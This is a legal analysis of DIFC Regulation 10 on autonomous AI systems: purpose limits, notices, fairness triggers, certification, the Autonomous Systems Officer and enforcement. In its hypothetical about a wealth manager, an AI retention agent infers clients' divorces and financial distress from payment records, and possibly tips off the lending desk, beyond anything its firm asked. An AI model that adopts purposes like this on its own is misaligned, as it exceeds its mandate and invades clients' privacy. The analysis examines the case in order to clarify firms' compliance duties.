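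The example probably refers to human-approved purposes. If a System proposes a purpose and a person approves it, the purpose is not, strictly speaking, human-defined. This reading removes the conflict and gives the word "otherwise" a function. It also fits Regulation 10.2.2(b)(ii), which requires the notice to describe all the human-defined principles and limits that govern self-defined purposes. The drafters evidently had the purpose limit in mind when they wrote the notice rules.

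The example may instead cover non-commercial Systems, but only if "for commercial use" qualifies every verb in Regulation 10.3.2, which is the weaker reading. Or the drafters may have made a mistake. The example's wording resembles the definition of a System, which includes self-defined purposes without limits, and the drafters may not have adjusted it to match the prohibition.

It is much harder to argue that a notice makes an otherwise prohibited System lawful, because Regulation 10.3.2 has no exception for Systems that users know about.

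The 2026 proposals may add a smaller inconsistency. According to Hadef & Partners, they would broaden "principles" to "policy frameworks" in Regulation 10.2.2(b). Hadef & Partners mentions no change to the purpose limit in its summary. If the new term replaced "principles" throughout the notice rules, firms would describe the "policy frameworks" behind purposes that a system defines for itself, but would still need "principles" to make those purposes lawful.

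### A wealth manager's retention agent

Suppose a wealth manager in the DIFC tells an AI agent to reduce the number of clients who leave. The agent can read transaction records and draft messages for advisers. It finds that clients often leave after a divorce or when they run short of money, so it starts to infer both from payments to family lawyers, a second rent payment or a fall in deposits. Nobody at the firm had mentioned either.

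The firm's best argument is that it defined the purpose, to keep clients, and that the inferences are only steps towards it. This is fairly strong on the ordinary meaning of "purpose", since the agent infers a divorce in order to keep a client. It also gets some support from the AEPD's suggestion that firms start by comparing an agent with a person who does the same job. A human adviser who noticed a divorce and rang the client would not obviously be pursuing a new purpose. But the comparison is less helpful under Regulation 10, because any new purpose the adviser did form would still be defined by a human.

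However, few clients would expect their wealth manager to search every payment for signs of a failing marriage, and the firm could try to keep clients without doing so. Under the test of necessity and reasonable expectation, drawing these inferences is probably a separate purpose. The firm's argument fails altogether if the agent also starts to warn the lending desk about clients in distress, because that is a credit purpose that nobody set.

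A cautious firm would therefore want more than the instruction to reduce departures. Regulation 10.3.2(a) does not explicitly require anything in writing, but the firm would struggle to prove its case without a record from before the inferences began. The record could take any of these forms:

| Type of purpose | What the firm should have written down beforehand | Allowed if high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
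| Human-defined | An instruction to use transaction records to find clients who may be divorcing or short of money, so that an adviser can offer them a review | Yes |
| Human-approved | A rule that the agent must propose new purposes and wait, and a dated approval of this one by a named person | Yes |
| Self-defined | A principle, such as "identify changes in clients' lives that affect their investment plans", and constraints, such as which records the agent may read and a ban on using the results for credit or pricing | No |

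The constraints have to permit what the agent does. If the firm had prohibited inferences about family life, the divorce inferences would breach its own constraints. Because the agent must be unable to break the prohibition, the firm would also need technical controls, perhaps ones that remove payments to law firms from the records before the agent processes them.

The processing could still be unlawful even if a person had defined its purpose. The firm probably collected the records to manage clients' money and meet its legal duties, so under Article 9 it would have to show that looking for divorces is compatible with those purposes. It may also have to update the Commissioner, because Regulation 3 gives a firm 30 days to report processing that differs from what it originally notified. The firm therefore needs a way to find out what new purposes its agent has adopted.

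Special categories of data include health and sex life (Squire Patton Boggs, 2020), but not divorce or financial distress. An agent that inferred distress from a client's hospital bills could easily end up processing health data. The ICO warns that agents may infer special category data even when their purpose does not involve any, and suggests that firms consider technical measures to prevent this.

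If the processing is high-risk under Regulation 10.3.3, a person must define or approve its purpose, and the other conditions for high-risk processing also apply. It then matters much more whether the inferences are a purpose or just a step. In ordinary processing, a firm that fails to show they are a step can still rely on well-drafted principles and constraints, but in high-risk processing it can't. If the agent had been inferring divorces for three weeks before a manager noticed and approved, the approval would cover only what the agent did afterwards.

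## How firms show compliance and who settles the meaning

Regulation 10.2.2 lists what a Deployer or Operator must produce to account for its System. It applies where people use an "application or website service" that employs a System to process personal data. A lender's online loan form plainly counts, but it is less clear whether a model that scores a spreadsheet overnight does. The ordinary meaning of "application" covers most software. Because the duty applies to "a Deployer or an Operator", a bank and the vendor that runs its credit model should agree which of them prepares each document.

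The Regulation does not link the documents to the design principles, so the last column of this table is interpretation.

| Document | Who can get it | Can the firm redact it? | Principle it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about the System | Users, on first use | No | Transparent |
| Evidence that the System meets audit and certification requirements | Any affected party, on request | Yes | Accountable |
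| Evidence of algorithms that call in a human when a result may be unfair, with a risk and impact assessment | Any affected party, on request | Yes | Ethical and fair |
| The same for access to data by government authorities | Any relevant party, on request | Yes | Secure |
| The same for breaches of Regulation 9, on digital marketing and cookies | Any relevant party, on request | Yes | Transparent |
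| Register of uses | Any relevant party, on request | No | Accountable |
| Other information that shows compliance | The Commissioner, on request | No | Any |

### The notice

The notice is the only document that a firm must hand over without being asked. It must describe the purposes of the processing, the System's output, how the firm uses that output, the principles behind the System's design and its built-in safeguards. The bank might explain that its model never receives an applicant's religion and that a loan officer reviews borderline refusals.

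It must also explain how the System affects people's rights. Under Article 29(1)(h)(ix) of the Law, a firm whose technology prevents people from exercising a right must tell them so and satisfy itself that they understand. For instance, erasing one customer's data from a trained model may be very hard. This protection had "limited exposure" before Regulation 10, according to DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), submitted to the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities.

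Regulation 10 requires notice to "users", who are not always the people whose data the System processes. If a loan officer enters a customer's loan application, the officer is the user and the customer might never see the notice. DIFC's guidance describes the aim as informing the people the processing may affect, so a cautious bank would give the notice to both.

### Evidence that the System calls in a human

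Under Regulation 10.2.2(d), a firm must provide evidence of "any algorithm(s)" that make the System seek human intervention when its processing may be unfair or discriminatory to a Data Subject. This probably requires the firm to have such an algorithm, because the parallel clauses on government access and digital marketing refer to "an algorithm or algorithms", which implies that one exists, and it would be odd if firms could comply by building nothing. A firm without one could still argue that it has nothing to show.

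One way the bank could build its trigger is to score each application a second time with a different home district and send the case to a loan officer if the decision changes. Another is to compare groups every month and suspend automatic refusals when the gap between them passes a limit. The first method fits the clause better because the clause concerns the effect on "a Data Subject", but some kinds of bias are visible only across many decisions.

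The choice of measure matters as much as the method. In the earlier lending example, the two groups had the same error rates, but their approval rates differed by 18 points. A trigger set at a 10-point gap in approval rates would prompt human review, while one based on error rates would not. The evidence may therefore be most useful for showing which meaning of "fair" the bank has adopted.

The accompanying assessment must cover the risk of unjust bias and the risk that the System will carry out High Risk Processing. According to DIFC's award entry, a firm must assess whether its processing is high-risk before it puts the System into use.

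### The register, and who may ask for what

The register records what the firm uses its Systems for and why the processing is necessary and proportionate. It must also cover how people can exercise their rights, whether the firm will use the System solely to make automated decisions, which third parties and authorities receive the data and where they are located, and what safeguards apply to exports.

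The Regulations do not define "affected party" or "relevant party", so under Regulation 1.1.3 the terms have their natural meaning. An applicant refused a loan is clearly affected. A charity that campaigns against discrimination in lending probably isn't, but it might be "relevant", which seems to be the wider term. If so, the charity could ask for the register but not for the evidence on unfair results, the document it would most want. Regulation 10.2.2 also sets no deadline for a reply.

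A firm may redact or summarise the evidence on certification and on human intervention, but only as far as it needs to protect its intellectual property or comply with other laws. The firm first decides what is necessary. The Commissioner can then demand the full version and order changes to the redactions.

This permission doesn't cover the register, perhaps by oversight. The register must include the contractual obligations of Processors and Sub-processors, which firms usually treat as confidential. On a literal reading, the bank would have to show these obligations to any relevant party, though it could presumably describe them without handing over the contracts.

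### Outside standards

The notice must also identify the codes, certifications or principles that the System's designers followed. Regulation 10.2.2(b)(v) suggests several sources, including the OECD, UNESCO, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Dubai Digital Authority and guidelines from the UAE's financial regulators. The Commissioner can designate others. Lexis Middle East's *Dubai* (2023), reporting the DIFC's announcement of the rule, described a "plug-and-play space" in which firms apply "best-fit principles".

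DIFC would accept any framework "within reason", subject to consultation if the Commissioner asks for it. It argues that governments and international bodies are all writing their own AI rules, and a firm shouldn't need a new framework for each of them. A bank with offices in New York, London and the DIFC that already follows NIST's framework can name it in the notice and reuse its existing tests and records.

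The drawback is that two firms can claim to meet the same principle by quite different standards. Suppose one bank follows a detailed technical standard and measures its error rates for men and women every month, while another adopts a one-page set of international principles and has its board endorse them. Both can truthfully cite a recognised source for their fairness commitment, and an applicant comparing their notices would learn little about which bank is fairer.

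This objection is weaker in law than in practice. Regulation 10 does not treat following an outside standard as proof of compliance, so the second bank's System must still meet Regulation 10.3.1. However, the design principles are so general that firms will look to their chosen standard for most of the detail, and the Commissioner may find it hard to fault a firm that followed a standard the Regulation mentions.

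Firms also can't cite a standard and then ignore it. Regulation 6.2 lets the Commissioner investigate complaints of unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading notices and misleading public claims about certifications or adherence to principles and codes. A bank that advertises its use of NIST's framework but never ran the tests it planned under that framework could face enforcement for the claim, even if its model is fair. The rule gives firms some incentive to promise little, because vague commitments carry less risk of enforcement.

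The June 2026 proposals respond to part of the problem. As Hadef & Partners describe them, they would make three relevant changes:

- "Policy frameworks" would replace "principles" in Regulation 10.2.2(b), so that firms could cite a wider range of governance documents.
- Where no suitable code, certification or policy framework exists yet, the notice would have to describe the firm's measures for privacy by design and by default, meaning protections built into the System and switched on from the start. The Commissioner could also request an impact assessment or convene a body to review and audit the System.
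- A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification frameworks.

The first change gives firms more choice, so if anything it makes their notices harder to compare. The second closes a gap, because a firm with a novel System can currently say that no code fits it and leave that part of the notice almost empty. Regulation 11 could do the most to answer the objection, since the Commissioner would have to decide which schemes are good enough. Hadef & Partners expect it to spare some firms from starting a second certification from scratch. But if the Commissioner recognised both a lenient scheme and a strict one, the differences between firms would remain and would have official approval.

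### Certification for high-risk processing

A firm must meet all the conditions that Regulation 10.3.3 sets for high-risk processing under sub-clause (a). Even with an ASO and approved purposes, it can't use a System until the Commissioner has set certification requirements and the System meets them. Mayer Brown's list of conditions replaces the Regulation's "and" with "or", which would let a bank skip certification by appointing an ASO.

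Law firms and consultants disagree about whether the certification requirements exist yet. Mayer Brown wrote in January 2026 that it expected guidance on certification later that year, both for Systems in general and for high-risk ones. But the compliance consultancy Waystone reported in its newsletter, *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024*, that the Commissioner published an accreditation and certification framework in September 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Dubai AI Seal identifying trusted AI providers* also dates the framework to 2024.

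Mayer Brown is most likely out of date on high-risk Systems and right about the rest. Waystone describes the 2024 framework as aimed at firms that use or supply Systems for high-risk processing. DIFC had promised general requirements as well in its guidance, but the framework does not appear to include them. The high-risk requirements may also change, because DIFC promised "greater clarity" on certification in a June 2026 press release published by Mid-East.Info.

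Regulation 10.3.3 works as a ban until the requirements exist, and the guidance confirms that DIFC intended this. Using any System for this kind of high-risk processing, however safe, was therefore apparently unlawful from September 2023 to September 2024. If Mayer Brown were right about high-risk Systems, the ban would still have applied in January 2026.

The first part of the framework covers how an organisation becomes an Accredited Certification Body, and the second covers how such a body certifies a System. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, a machine-generated summary, lists independence, expertise and transparent complaints procedures among the criteria for accreditation. According to Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, an applicant for certification needs an internal AI governance framework and other organisational and technical measures.

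There seem to be very few certifiers. A webinar page from the law firm Pinsent Masons, *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), described White Label Consultancy, a privacy consultancy, as "currently the only external" accredited body in November 2025. The word "external" leaves open the possibility of a certifier within the DIFC itself. The number may also have grown since then. DIFC publishes a list of approved bodies, according to The Executive Brief's *DIFC starts 30-day AI data rules consultation, with new Regulation 11 underway*. A single certifier could easily become a bottleneck, but it would apply one interpretation of the principles to everyone.

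DIFC also runs an accelerator programme that tests the privacy protections built into a System. Waystone's guide reports that the programme has had a soft launch. According to a GCC LexAI summary, applicants supply a design document and demonstration materials, and sign a non-disclosure agreement on request. The programme is open to firms outside the DIFC, so it could help a foreign vendor give its DIFC customers the contractual assurances they need.

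### The Autonomous Systems Officer

The current text requires the ASO to have the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and tasks as a data protection officer (DPO), who oversees a firm's compliance with the Law. A firm that engages in High Risk Processing Activities already needs a DPO, so it could avoid a second appointment by giving one person both jobs.

DIFC's own survey casts doubt on that. Between March and May 2025 it asked businesses in the zone what the role should involve. DIFC's summary, in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Award entries*, concludes that the ASO is "not just a DPO rebrand" but a senior role that requires knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics, cybersecurity and risk management. Respondents prioritized bias monitoring, compliance, impact assessments and oversight of deployment over purely technical work. They expected the ASO to report directly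 to the chief executive and the board. The report put suitable pay at $100,000 to $200,000, presumably per year.

The summary does not give the number of respondents or the response rate, so it is hard to know how representative these views are. A large bank could easily absorb the salary, but for a fund manager with ten staff and one high-risk model, it might be more than the model saves.

DIFC published the full report in August 2025 and began work on amendments based on it. The 2026 proposals would require the ASO to have regulatory, technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a DPO. Hadef & Partners advise firms not to assume their DPO qualifies. A firm that doesn't need an ASO would still have to make someone responsible for overseeing its Systems, which would give the accountability principle a clearer minimum than it has now.

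### Who decides what the principles mean

The Commissioner is the first to interpret the principles, through guidance, directions to firms and the approval of certification bodies. An advisory committee recommends improvements to the Regulation and its guidance. According to DIFC's award entry, the committee's members include other data protection authorities and privacy organisations such as the Future of Privacy Forum. A certifier must also interpret the principles when it assesses a System.

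Where the Commissioner has issued no guidance, firms can consult guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Law is largely based on the UK's data protection regime, and that the ICO's guidance on most relevant topics "would apply", but the same page states that it has no legal force. The case for relying on ICO guidance is also weaker for Regulation 10 than for the Law as a whole, because the Regulation's main definitions have other origins, so ICO guidance is unlikely to settle what "human-approved" means.

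*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, is helpful on whether a firm must be able to explain each decision or only its processing in general. It distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and managed its system, from outcome-based ones, which cover what happened in a particular case. It treats both as useful, and one of its main types of explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical language, which is very close to the DIFC's wording. A bank that followed the guidance would publish a general account of its credit model and also tell a refused applicant about, say, the two missed card payments that led to the refusal. The guidance supports the stricter reading of the clause, that a firm must be able to explain each decision, but doesn't make that reading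 binding, since it isn't a statutory code even in the UK.

The DIFC Courts have final authority. Under Article 63 of the Law, anyone who disagrees with the Commissioner's finding on whether a firm broke the Law can appeal within 30 days. The court can make its own findings of fact and any orders it considers just, and it does not have to follow the Commissioner's guidance.

### Complaints, fines and enforcement

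A Data Subject can challenge the outcome of a System's processing under Regulation 10.3.5 by complaining to the Commissioner. The complaint must identify the Controller, set out the facts in detail and specify the remedy sought. A refused applicant will rarely know enough about the model to do this well, so the evidence available under Regulation 10.2.2 could help considerably.

The Commissioner can investigate or mediate, and closes most investigations within six months. According to DIFC, most settlements involve an apology, a release of information or something similar. This probably suits complainants who want a quick answer, but it does little to clarify the law, because other firms can't learn what "fair" means from a private settlement.

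The Commissioner's office also starts at least 100 inspections a year, using an automated questionnaire. It chooses firms by factors such as their activity, number of employees and previous fines. A questionnaire can establish whether a bank has a register or an ASO much more easily than whether its model is biased.

Regulation 10 does not set its own scale of fines. The 2025 amendments introduced fines of $25,000 to $50,000 for failures such as not carrying out a mandatory impact assessment, according to Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law*. The Commissioner can also fine firms for other contraventions under Article 62(3) of the Law. If the fine for operating without an ASO were on the same scale, the maximum would be half the lowest salary in DIFC's survey report. An order to stop processing would therefore worry many firms more than a fine.

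A firm can object to a fine, and the Commissioner can't recover the money until that objection is resolved. If the Commissioner confirms the fine, the firm has 30 days to apply to the court.

The website Noqta (2026) gives 1 January 2026 as the compliance deadline and says enforcement has begun. Pinsent Masons' November 2025 page also referred to approaching "compliance deadlines", which is consistent with that date. But Regulation 10 has been in force since September 2023, and its text contains no such deadline. If the date is accurate, it probably marks the end of a period of leniency rather than the start of the legal duty.

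DIFC publishes decision notices and the number of fines on its website. Neither Mayer Brown's January 2026 guide nor Hadef & Partners' article on the 2026 proposals mentions a decision under Regulation 10, although either firm would have had an obvious reason to report a ruling on any of the five principles.
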